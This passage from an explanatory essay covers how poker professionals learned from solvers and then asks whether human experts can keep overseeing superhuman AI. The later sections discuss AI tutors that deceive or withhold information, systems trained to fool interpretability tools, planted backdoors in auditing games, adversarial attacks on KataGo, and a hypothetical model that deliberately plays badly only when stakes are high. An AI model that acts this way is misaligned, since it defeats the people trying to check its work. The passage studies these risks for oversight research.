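OpenAI's 722 manuscripts could provide a fairer sample, because they include proofs that nobody has found interesting enough to write about. Researchers could choose 50 at random and give two specialists a week to study each one. They could then count how many proofs both specialists can explain without notes, and how many contain an idea that either specialist can use on a problem the manuscript does not mention.

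## How poker professionals absorbed solver strategies

Poker professionals study with solvers, programs that compute an approximate equilibrium strategy for a specified situation. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The solution to a hand is often a set of probabilities, such as calling a bet 57 percent of the time and folding otherwise.

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. There are four rounds of betting. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. In the no-limit version, players may bet any amount up to all their chips.

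### Why players have to mix

Suppose two players have reached the last round with *P* dollars in the pot. One has either the winning hand or nothing, and can bet *B* dollars or check, which means not betting. The other has a middling hand that beats only a bluff.

If the bettor never bluffed, the other player would always fold, and winning hands would earn nothing extra. If the bettor bluffed with every losing hand, the other player might do best to call every time. Because an opponent can exploit any fixed habit, both players need a mixed strategy, in which they choose among actions at random with set probabilities.

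Let *c* be the probability of a call. A bluff wins the pot when the opponent folds and loses the bet when the opponent calls, so it breaks even when

$$(1-c)P-cB=0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c=\frac{P}{P+B}$$

Let *b* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins the pot and the bet from a bluff, and loses *B* to a winning hand. It breaks even when

$$b(P+B)-(1-b)B=0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{B}{P+2B}$$

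Each player's frequency removes the other's reason to prefer one action. For several sizes of bet, the formulas give:

| Size of bet | How often to call | Share of bets that are bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the pot | 57% | 30% |
| The pot | 50% | 33% |
| Twice the pot | 33% | 40% |
| Ten times the pot | 9% | 48% |

A very large bet can be worthwhile even though opponents rarely call it. A winning hand earns *P* + *cB* on average, where *P* is the pot, *B* is the bet and *c* is the probability of a call. That is 1.5 times the pot if opponents call a pot-sized bet half the time, and 1.9 times the pot if they call a bet ten times as large about 9% of the time.

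These results assume that the bettor knows for certain who has the better hand, that the other player cannot raise, and that neither player's cards change the odds of what the other holds. They also assume that the bettor has enough losing hands to bluff with. In a real game, a strong hand sometimes loses to a stronger one, which makes huge bets riskier.

The idea of balancing bluffs is much older than solvers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that bluffing is part of the best strategy in a simplified poker game, as Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* recounts. Players needed computers to work out how often to bluff in the full game.

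### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker programs have found their strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, a method from 2007. The program plays against itself and keeps a running total for every action, called its regret, of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual strategy. It works as follows:

1. Start by giving every action the same probability.
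2. At each decision, calculate what each action would earn against the opponent's current strategy. Weight the result by how often the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that decision.
3. Subtract what the current mixture earns, and add the difference to the action's regret.
4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their regrets, treating negative regrets as zero.
5. Repeat many times, then average the strategies from all the rounds.

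In symbols, if $v_t(a)$ is the weighted value of action $a$ in round $t$ and $v_t(\sigma_t)$ is the value of the mixture the program used, then

$$R_T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(v_t(a)-v_t(\sigma_t)\big),\qquad \sigma_{T+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R_T(a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R_T(a'),0)}$$

If no action has a positive regret, the program chooses among them equally.

Suppose the pot is $100 and one player can bet $200. That player has the winning hand half the time and always bets it. The program has to learn how often that player should bluff with a losing hand and how often the opponent should call.

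In the first round, a bluff wins $100 half the time and loses $200 half the time, for an average of −$50. The bettor has a losing hand half the time, so the weighted value is −$25. Checking earns nothing, so an equal mixture of the two earns −$12.50. Relative to that mixture, bluffing has a regret of −12.5 and checking has a regret of 12.5.

For the other player, a call loses $200 to a winning hand, with a weight of ½, and wins $300 from a bluff, with a weight of ¼. Its value is also −$25, so calling gets −12.5 and folding gets 12.5. The first three rounds go like this:

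| Round | Bluffs with losing hands | Calls | New regrets: bluff, check | New regrets: call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −12.5, 12.5 | −12.5, 12.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 37.5, 12.5 | −112.5, 12.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 0% | 50, −25 | −100, 12.5 |

In round 2, the opponent folds to every bet. Bluffing would have been profitable, so the bettor starts to bluff in round 3. The frequent bluffs then raise the opponent's regret for not calling, until the opponent begins to call in round 7. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with two thirds of losing hands and the opponent calls a third of the time. The bettor makes two bluffs for every three bets with winning hands, so bluffs make up 40 percent of all bets, as the formula requires.

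This guarantee holds for any two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) used CFR+, a faster version of CFR, to almost perfectly solve two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. That game has about 10^13 decision points, while the two-player no-limit game has 10^161, so no-limit programs have to simplify the game, usually by grouping similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes.

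### What a solver takes in and returns

The user of a commercial solver enters the shared cards, the pot, the remaining chips and the bet sizes to consider. The user also enters each player's range, which is the set of private hands the player might hold and how likely each one is. For every hand at every decision, the solver returns how often to take each action and how much money each action earns on average.

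*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell et al., 2026) used a commercial solver whose solutions differ from an exact equilibrium by at most 0.3 percent of the pot. (One of the researchers works for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software.) This accuracy applies only to the situation the user describes. If the user leaves out a bet size, the solver cannot consider it, even if it is the best one. If the user enters the wrong ranges, the solution is for a different game from the one being played.

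A solver table also does not explain why two similar hands call for different actions, as Wang and colleagues point out. A player may check a strong hand because it can win without a bet, but bet a weaker one because some bluffs are needed. Looking at one hand does not reveal the reason, which depends on all the other hands the player might have held.

### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017, a program called Libratus played two-player no-limit hold'em against four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Tuomas Sandholm and his doctoral student Noam Brown had developed it at Carnegie Mellon University. After 120,000 hands in 20 days, Libratus led by $1,766,250 in chips, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

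That is about $15 per hand, or 0.147 big blinds. The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand, here $100. Brown and Sandholm calculate in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that luck alone would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 matches.

Libratus had a rough strategy for the whole game and computed a more detailed one for the later rounds of each hand as it played. It made no general attempt to exploit the professionals' mistakes, because that would have opened it to exploitation. Instead, it used their bets to find gaps in its own strategy, and Sandholm said it patched the three most important ones each night. (Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus as based on a neural network, but Brown and Sandholm's account of its parts does not include one.)

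The size of some bets surprised the professionals most. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown recalled that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Brown remembered professionals thinking for five minutes with the second-best possible hand. In the simplified game, an opponent should call a $10,000 bet into a $200 pot only 2 percent of the time, and almost half of such bets can be bluffs.

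Every evening, the professionals received a record of the cards Libratus had held in each hand. Normally they would have seen an opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands. They studied the records together and still lost, but they may have learned something. Even a player who had absorbed all of Libratus's strategy could only expect to break even against it.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, plays against five opponents. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, they report two experiments. Thirteen professionals, playing five at a time, faced one copy of Pluribus for 10,000 hands. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played another 5,000 hands against five copies. The margins below include a statistical correction for luck:

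| Match | Hands | Margin for Pluribus, in big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| One professional, five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Both results are statistically significant on the researchers' one-sided test, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Brown told Science News that a margin of 4.8 big blinds is about what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players (*Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*).

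The case for copying Pluribus depends on these results, because an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee against losses in games with more than two players. Such a game may have many equilibria, and if each player follows a different one, their strategies together may not form an equilibrium.

Pluribus's play contradicted one human convention and supported another. It often made donk bets, which means opening the betting in a round after only calling in the previous one. Players traditionally regarded this as a beginner's mistake. Pluribus also gave up limping, which means entering a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising, except from the one seat where calling costs only half as much. Professionals already thought limping was wrong, and Pluribus's play independently supports their view because it learned without human games.

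### How professionals study

Brown and Sandholm did not release Pluribus's code, but professionals can study with commercial solvers that cost a few hundred dollars. PioSOLVER, one of the best known, went on sale in 2015. Liv Boeree, a former professional, told Scientific American that anyone who played against the best at high stakes without studying solvers would get "eaten alive".

Players memorise what the solver does in simple, common situations. They can practise with a program that deals a hand and shows how much value their decision lost. This is like drilling chess openings, except that the correct answer may be to mix two actions, each at a set frequency.

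Players cannot memorize the rest of the game. There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards and 1,755 essentially different sets of first three shared cards, so a table with just one decision for each combination would have more than two million entries, far outside Michie's human window. Players therefore group hands by purpose, into categories such as strong hands, possible bluffs and hands that could improve, and group the shared cards by features such as high cards or matching suits.

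Players compare solver solutions for different sets of shared cards to look for a general rule. For example, suppose one player raised before the shared cards were dealt, mostly with high cards, and the other called with many middling ones. A 6 or a 7 among the shared cards then helps the caller more often than the raiser. If the solutions contain many donk bets (bets the caller makes into the raiser) when such cards appear, and few when an ace appears, a player can infer when to make one without memorising a frequency for each card.

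Researchers have tried to extract rules of this kind automatically. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, used machine learning to find a simple rule that people can apply and that does much better than the best earlier rule. The comparison measures how good the rule is, but a teacher also needs to know how well people play after learning it.

Professionals also use solvers to prepare for particular opponents. They fix the opponent's strategy at one decision, including its errors, and have the solver recompute everything else. Suppose an opponent calls a pot-sized bet 60 percent of the time instead of 50. In a $100 pot, a bluff then loses $20 on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20), so the solver's strategy no longer includes any bluffs. The same would happen if the opponent called 51 percent of the time. Because a small error in the estimated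 calling rate can reverse the answer, players need to know how reliable their estimate is.

To mix actions at the table, a player needs a source of randomness. Someone who wants to call 57 percent of the time can glance at a watch and call if the second hand is in the first 34 seconds of the minute. The player can also spin a marked chip and decide by where the mark points.

Without help, people find it hard to be random. Elias said that mixing was Pluribus's main strength and that most people cannot do it consistently, as AFP reported in *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019). The economists Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley reported in 2010 that world-class poker players' choices in simple laboratory games were generally not close to the equilibrium. However, those games were unfamiliar, so the players may have mixed better at the poker table.

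### Concepts and memorised frequencies

Memorising "call 57 percent" helps a player only against a bet of three quarters of the pot. A player who understands why the number is right has learned a concept, and can work out that a bet of 60 percent of the pot requires calling 62.5 percent of the time. That player should also notice when the assumptions behind the formula fail.

Another concept is the blocker, a card in a player's hand that the opponent therefore cannot have. If three of the shared cards are spades, an opponent could hold any of 45 pairs from the other ten spades to complete a flush (five cards of one suit). If the player holds one of those ten, only 36 pairs are left. The ace of spades is an especially attractive card to bluff with because it also rules out the strongest of those flushes. A player who understands blockers can choose good bluffs with combinations of shared cards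 they have never studied.

Brown says that professionals had long ignored very large bets because weak players made them for no good reason. The size is easy to copy, but players who copied only that would repeat the weak players' mistake. To make such bets work, they also need to learn the right situations for them and the right balance of winning hands and bluffs.

Wang and colleagues tested whether written rules could teach language models, rather than human players, how often a solver takes each action. They trained a decision tree on solver output and used it to find pairs of hands that looked similar but required different actions. They turned each contrast into a short rule and gave it to a language model before it predicted the solver's frequencies for a new hand. Across eight model configurations, the average error fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and the models identified the solver's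 most frequent action 76.1 percent of the time, up from 57.2 percent.

The researchers hid the solver's answer for the new hand from the models, but the system that chose the rule had access to it. A player at the table must choose among many rules without that answer. The result therefore shows that short rules can carry information about a mixed strategy, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could learn a set of rules and then play well alone.

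### Did professional play change?

Brown says that all professionals now train with solvers and that very large bets have become much more popular at high stakes because of Libratus. Boeree says that most players who rejected solvers "got left behind". Keith Romer's 2022 report on solvers in The New York Times Magazine draws on interviews with professionals.

These accounts are good evidence that professionals study with solvers, since many people describe the same routine and have little reason to invent it. They are weaker evidence of what caused any particular change. Brown helped develop Libratus, and professionals could already buy a solver when Libratus played. The players Boeree remembers as left behind may have differed from the others in how hard they worked as well as in the software they used.

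Records of hands, called hand histories, could show whether players now make more large bets or donk bets. But poker is harder to study this way than Go, where Shin and colleagues could grade every professional move with one program. If the equilibrium is to call 57 percent of the time, a single call and a single fold are both correct, so researchers can check whether a player calls at the right frequency only by collecting many comparable decisions. They also usually see a player's cards only when the hand ends with players showing them, so successful bluffs usually stay hidden.

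Poker also had no equivalent of the large public chess databases as of *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023), which proposes a standard file format and suggests building such a database. Online poker sites hold enormous numbers of hands but have commercial reasons not to share them.

If average play moved closer to the solver's, even a complete record would leave several explanations open. Weaker players could have quit, with nobody learning anything. Some online players may cheat by consulting a solver during the game. Others may have learned from a coach or copied a successful opponent without seeing a solver. We also cannot tell from hand histories, as with Go records, whether players understand a strategy or have memorised it.

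Most of the poker evidence concerns how closely professionals agree with the solver, which is the weakest of the three grades of evidence. Researchers could test for transfer by giving professionals shared cards and bet sizes they have not studied and comparing their play with that of a group that studied other situations.

### Equilibrium play or exploitation

Professionals disagree about how closely to follow a solver when their opponents do not. An equilibrium strategy limits what an opponent can win, but it may earn less from a weak player than a strategy that exploits that player's mistakes. Igor Kurganov, a former professional, told Scientific American that exploiting an opponent's mistake makes a player exploitable in turn.

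A player whose opponent calls a $100 bet into a $100 pot 60 percent of the time can bluff at the balanced rate or stop bluffing. Balanced bluffing earns an average of $150 for each winning hand, after counting the bluffs, however often the opponent calls. Never bluffing earns 0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $200 = $160, but only $100 if the opponent notices and starts folding every time. Giving up bluffs therefore gains $10 if the opponent keeps calling too often and loses $50 if the opponent adjusts fully, so the player should do it only if the opponent is at least five times as likely to keep calling too often as to adjust fully.

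Some programs are built to take this risk. *Playing the Player* (2025) describes Patrick, which tries to exploit human errors and made a profit over 64,267 hands. This is encouraging, but luck has a large effect even over that many hands. If results vary with a standard deviation of about 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error is about 4 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly as large as the margin by which Pluribus beat the professionals. The result also doesn't show that the strategy would still win after those opponents had studied it.

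Equilibrium does not always determine how to respond to a mistake. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) analyses a betting game much like the simplified one above and finds infinitely many equilibrium strategies for the caller. If the best bet into a $100 pot is $200 but the opponent bets only $100, the caller must call at least half the time to stop bluffs from making a profit, and at most two thirds of the time to keep winning hands from earning more with the smaller bet. Any calling frequency in that range is consistent with equilibrium, so to choose one, the caller has to consider why the opponent bet the wrong amount.

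Most professionals combine equilibrium play with exploiting opponents' weaknesses. Scientific American reports that some teachers recommend starting a tournament close to equilibrium and exploiting opponents after observing their weaknesses. This is easier for players who have learned concepts as well as frequencies, because a player who knows what a frequency is meant to prevent can judge when that danger is absent.

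### How much the exact mixture matters

When an equilibrium strategy bets a hand 60 percent of the time and checks it 40 percent, both actions earn the same on average. If one earned more, the player could gain by choosing it every time, and the strategy would not be an equilibrium. A player who always bets this hand therefore loses nothing unless the opponent adjusts.

Opponents need a lot of information to adjust to a small error. Suppose 40 percent of a player's pot-sized bets are bluffs, instead of the balanced 33. In a $100 pot, an opponent who knew this could call every time and gain an average of 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = $20 per bet. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the opponent would need to see the cards behind about 400 bets. Large errors are easier to spot. If a player never bluffs, ten revealed bets are strong evidence of it, because a balanced player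 would show ten winning hands in a row less than 2 percent of the time.

Players can also use the randomness of the deal for some of the mixing. Suppose a player has 12 winning hands and 12 losing ones, all equally likely, and needs to bluff with half of the losing hands. The player can always bluff with the same six and never with the other six. Opponents can't see which hand the player has, so they still face two winning hands for every bluff. The player can use blockers to help choose the six.

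Exact frequencies are the hardest part of a solver's output to memorise, but players lose little by getting them slightly wrong against most human opponents. They lose more by choosing a lower-earning action that the solver never uses. Tests of what players have learned should therefore measure how much value their decisions lose, which a solver can calculate, as well as how closely their frequencies match the solver's.

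## Whether learned concepts could keep overseers competent

A poker professional who has learned the ideas behind a solver's strategy can judge when not to follow it. Some researchers hope that people can keep similar independence from far more capable systems. If experts keep learning what these systems learn, they might remain competent overseers, who are responsible for judging whether an AI system's outputs and conduct are acceptable.

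In 2018 Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the grandmaster study, showed that popular methods of interpreting neural networks do not explain how the networks work, according to Взгляд's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026). She then gave up on describing whole networks and decided to teach people at least part of what the networks had learned. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues say they ultimately want a world where human agency and capability "do not come second".

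Kim also has a personal reason. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, in which Kim says she wants her young children to become experts in something and keep the satisfaction of deep understanding. This is a hope about how people will live, and they could have that satisfaction and still supervise machines badly. Kim and colleagues make an argument more relevant to oversight, that people who keep up with language models will be better prepared for sudden changes in what the models can do.

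### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, had the more radical idea of not letting the system act at all. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which he warns is his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Developers would train a network to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. Olah calls such a system microscope AI.

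Olah explains the idea by comparison with Google Translate. People normally use the program for its translations, but a microscope for looking inside its network would give them access to the knowledge of languages it has built up. That knowledge matters much more than the network's answers. This approach has a safety benefit because a network that only makes predictions for people to study cannot do harm by taking actions of its own.

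Wulczyn and colleagues' cancer study comes close to this because pathologists learned the network's warning sign and then looked for it themselves. AlphaZero fits less well because it learned by choosing moves, though its moves have no effect outside the game.

Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, which are systems that act in the world. He therefore puts more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a system before its release. The grandmaster study gives an idea of the gap in performance, since players who had studied AlphaZero's solutions found its move in 47 percent of new puzzles, while AlphaZero itself would have chosen that move every time. Hubinger suggests that developers might still stick with microscopes for a while if the leading group were far enough ahead of its rivals.

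Most overseers will therefore probably face systems that act. For learned concepts to keep these overseers competent, four premises have to hold:

1. People can learn enough of what matters in a system's knowledge.
2. They can find it without relying on the system's honesty.
3. They can learn it as fast as the systems change.
4. Knowing it helps them judge the system.

### How much people could learn

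Only about 17 of every 1,000 candidate concepts from AlphaZero passed both of Schut and colleagues' filters, but this figure doesn't measure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. A better measure, which Schut and colleagues did not take, would be how much of the gap in strength between a grandmaster and AlphaZero closes once the grandmaster has learned every concept the method can find.

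Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* argues that scientific knowledge produced by AI may become incompatible with human understanding. According to the essay, chess engines have made top grandmasters stronger than any earlier generation, but people often trust the engines' play without being able to fully understand it. Science could be even harder to understand, because an AI system could change the concepts that a field uses to describe the world, while a chess engine cannot change how the pieces move.

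The essay borrows this point from Thomas Kuhn, a philosopher who argued that revolutions occasionally replace the basic concepts of science. Scientists took generations to absorb changes such as the theory of evolution, and AI systems might compress a comparable change into months. Systems that work mainly with one another would also have little need for human terms. The essay cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, as an early sign because some agents there stopped using English. This is weak evidence because, as the essay concedes, Moltbook is much closer to junk than to science.

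Mario Krenn, whose program Melvin designed quantum experiments, thinks computers will probably soon produce physics solutions that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because physicists aim to understand everything from first principles. Newsroom America adds that the grandmasters' way of learning may not work in science, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and scientists want to explain their methods to their peers.

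Olah expects something similar, but only past a certain point. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder, he suggests, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Stronger models become clearer again. Olah thinks the improvement will continue until about human level, after which the concepts will still be crisp but increasingly alien.

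AlphaZero plays chess far above human level, but the grandmasters seem to have learned some of its concepts, which is mildly encouraging. However, Schut and colleagues selected those concepts for being teachable, so the results provide little evidence about whether experts could learn the concepts they left out.

The Asimov Press essay proposes a "translation layer" to make machine discoveries easier to understand, which Krenn also hopes for. It would include systems that explain discoveries instead of making them, and new archives where people could question the findings. Such tools could make more knowledge accessible, but an overseer would have to trust the translator as well as the original system.

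People may also need less understanding than the essay assumes. It says that discoveries "that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", but its own example, the diabetes drug metformin, suggests otherwise. Millions of people have taken it although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. The essay fairly replies that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments. Doctors could rely on clinical trial results without knowing the mechanism, and an overseer could sometimes rely on tests in the same way, though tests only cover the conditions that somebody thought to try.

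How many of a system's concepts an overseer needs to learn therefore depends on where the system is likely to fail. An overseer of AlphaZero could ignore most of its concepts if those concepts were irrelevant to serious mistakes, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones are relevant.

### Learning from a system that may mislead

Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activations and the lines its search had considered. AlphaZero wrote no explanation that could have been false. But a language model that teaches through conversation selects what to tell the learner, so a deceptive model could withhold information.

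Kim and colleagues accept that their proposed tutor has this limit and say that direct inspection may be better where the stakes are high. They think developers should help people catch up now, while most advanced models do not consistently show severe and overt deception. They wrote this in 2025, and the argument is weaker if that period is short.

They also describe "open-model surgery", a way to make deception harder. Researchers would talk to a model while changing its internal workings, for instance by switching off a connection or strengthening an activation. The model would have to explain the effects as they happened. Kim and colleagues compare this to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery, and to an interrogation in which the police can check a suspect's answers against physical evidence.

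A liar would have more to keep consistent under these conditions, but Kim and colleagues report no experiment. A contradiction might also come from damage caused by the intervention. To tell whether lying or damage caused it, researchers would need some independent idea of what the altered part does, which is what they hoped to learn from the model.

Extraction has its own weakness because it depends on the system being right. Schut and colleagues treated AlphaZero's preferences as correct both when they extracted concepts and when they marked the players' answers. If AlphaZero misjudged a whole class of positions, the method could extract the error as a concept, and a player who learned it would get a better score for repeating it.

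A more capable system might also defeat the inspection. Hubinger says auditing could catch ordinary problems as long as the system isn't actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. Developers who train a system to look good under those tools may instead teach it to fool the tools. So although extracting concepts from activations avoids relying on what a system says, it still requires that the activations have not become misleading.

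Olah's team tested its tools with an auditing game. One researcher secretly modifies a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then tries to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The game tests whether the tools can find a deliberate fault, but the human who hides it may be much less inventive than a superhuman system.

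In 2020, James Miller and colleagues proposed an experiment with chess programs that give advice and may be trying to mislead the player. Such an adviser could be honest most of the time. If it misled the player on one move in 50, and the player had time to check 20 moves chosen at random, the chance of checking at least one bad move would be

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33$$

The player would also have to recognise the bad move, and a clever adviser would mislead only where a mistake was hard to see.

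The best protection is a source of answers that the system does not control, such as the hospital records in the cancer study or a mathematical proof. An overseer may have no such check on advice about future events until it is too late to use it.

### Keeping up with new versions

Each grandmaster spent up to five hours on three or four concepts, including solving puzzles, or about 75 to 100 minutes per concept. By Schut and colleagues' informal measure, AlphaZero's games varied in 412 more independent directions than human games did at layer 19 of the network. If each direction were one concept, learning all 412 at the grandmasters' pace would take 515 to 690 hours, or about three to four months of full-time study.

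AI models also change over a few months. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped find the Jacobian counterexample in July 2026, and by mid-November researchers were using Fable 5.2, Взгляд reports. Judging by the numbering, there was probably a version in between, which would mean a new one arrived roughly every eight or nine weeks.

An overseer might not have to start again each time. Let *K* be the number of concepts in a system, *r* the share that changes with each version, *h* the hours needed to learn one and *w* the hours available each week. The overseer can keep up if

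$$\frac{h\,r\,K}{w}\le m$$

where *m* is the number of weeks between versions. With 412 concepts, an hour and a half for each and a 40-hour week, learning everything would take about 15 weeks. If new versions came every eight weeks, the overseer could keep up as long as each one changed no more than about half of the concepts.

These figures are probably much too favourable. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the final puzzles, and the calculation leaves out the time researchers spent finding the concepts and preparing the lessons. It also covers only chess. A general-purpose model works in hundreds of fields, so hundreds of specialists would have to study it, and none of them would understand the whole system.

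Olah's team was developing model diffing to reduce the work. Researchers would systematically compare two models and describe the differences in terms of concepts, so that overseers could study only what had changed. Schut and colleagues did something similar when they looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. But a comparison helps less if the versions differ a lot, as AlphaZero's training runs did in their choice of opening.

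People can also teach one another, as the participants in Brinkmann and colleagues' study did. This spreads a concept faster than having everyone learn it from the machine, but the first expert still has to keep up with new versions of the machine.

### The blind spot in KataGo

Domain knowledge has helped people find where superhuman systems fail, and the best example comes from Go. A player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, so players have to judge whether a surrounded group can survive. KataGo, the program Shin and colleagues used to grade professional moves, is usually far better at judging this than any person.

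Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo without necessarily playing good Go. The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. AlphaZero-style programs normally look ahead as if the opponent chose moves the same way they do. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could search for moves that KataGo would answer badly.

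The adversary started from random play. Wang and colleagues first matched it against an early version of KataGo, moved on to stronger versions as the adversary improved, and then let KataGo search further ahead. They could run positions through KataGo's network but did not use its weights. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary found that it could get KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surround the ring and capture it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

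Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. However, human amateurs could beat the adversary, which was not a strong player in general.

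Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from records of the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and another superhuman program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the method against several more programs. An amateur ranked 5 kyu, well below professional level, also reported success with it, according to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

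This was the kind of learning that the grandmaster study tested for. Pelrine studied one machine's solutions, understood the idea and used it in new games. His grasp of it may even have been more general than the adversary's. He could adjust to a different opponent, while the adversary, without further training, won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero because it still chose moves as if Leela Zero would reply like KataGo.

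### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with these rings. KataGo soon defended well against the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the new networks, and it then won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the usual design of the network with a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently. New attackers defeated all three:

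| Defence | What the new attacker did | Visits by the defending program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Induced it to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | Captured a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captured a long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captured a ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |

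(The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, estimates that it was just short of superhuman strength.)

These rings all pose the same problem to a person. Tseng and colleagues say that the variations are subtle and make little difference to how hard the attack is to stop, and that people can easily tell novices how to defend. KataGo learned to handle the examples it had practised but not the next variation. A human overseer who had learned the concept would have an advantage, because they could have warned about all the variations.

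### Who found the flaw

The same history counts against the idea that overseers will become competent by learning from the system. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals practised against it and used it to analyse their games. Their play improved over those years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their program did.

Schut and colleagues represent human and machine knowledge as overlapping sets. Sound judgement of rings belongs to *H* − *M*, the things that people know and the machine does not, whereas research on machine-unique knowledge studies *M* − *H*. Learning all of KataGo's concepts would therefore not have revealed that it judged rings badly. A student who adopted its evaluations too faithfully might even have started to misjudge rings in the same way. Overseers therefore have to keep some of their own ways of judging,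 as well as learn the machine's.

Interpretability contributed only after the attack. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in positions with a complete ring and in positions where one changed stone broke it. A few groups of activations at layer 26 differed sharply, and training on ring positions altered the same groups. This suggests that the weakness was detectable in the network's activations, but the researchers already knew what to look for. An overseer with only the activations would have had to distinguish these differences from a great many harmless ones.

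The auditing game could directly test whether learned concepts help overseers. Researchers would secretly train a fault into a strong chess engine and ask two groups of experts to find it. One group would first study concepts from the original engine, while the other spent the same time on ordinary chess training. If the first group found the fault more often, that would be evidence that machine concepts help people judge a machine, which the Go results do not show.

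### What a system's chess says about its aims

Even a person who understood everything a system knew about its domain might not know what it would do with that knowledge. Suppose someone built two programs around AlphaZero's network. One plays to win, by choosing moves that lead to the positions the network rates highest for its own side, and the other plays to lose, by choosing moves that lead to the positions rated lowest. Both programs contain the same concepts because they use the same network.

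Nobody could tell the programs apart by studying the network's concepts alone, but a chess player could do it by watching a few moves, because a program that plays to lose plays badly. Domain knowledge lets the overseer recognise bad work. If nobody understood strong chess any more, a program could play slightly below its ability and nobody would notice without another program's help.

The harder case is a system that does good work almost all the time. A program might play to win in 10,000 ordinary games and play to lose only when a world title is at stake. An overseer who watched the ordinary games would see excellent chess and learn nothing about the exception. To find it beforehand, researchers would have to trace what determines whether the system uses its evaluation or reverses it. That mechanism has little to do with chess, and Kim and colleagues leave such searches for hidden goals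 to methods that inspect a model's internal mechanisms.

Expertise in a domain is therefore more useful for judging a system's outputs than for judging its intentions. Overseeing a system with a narrow task may mostly involve judging its outputs. But if a system can act in many domains, its most important outputs may fall outside what any one expert has learned.

### Letting other AI systems do the checking

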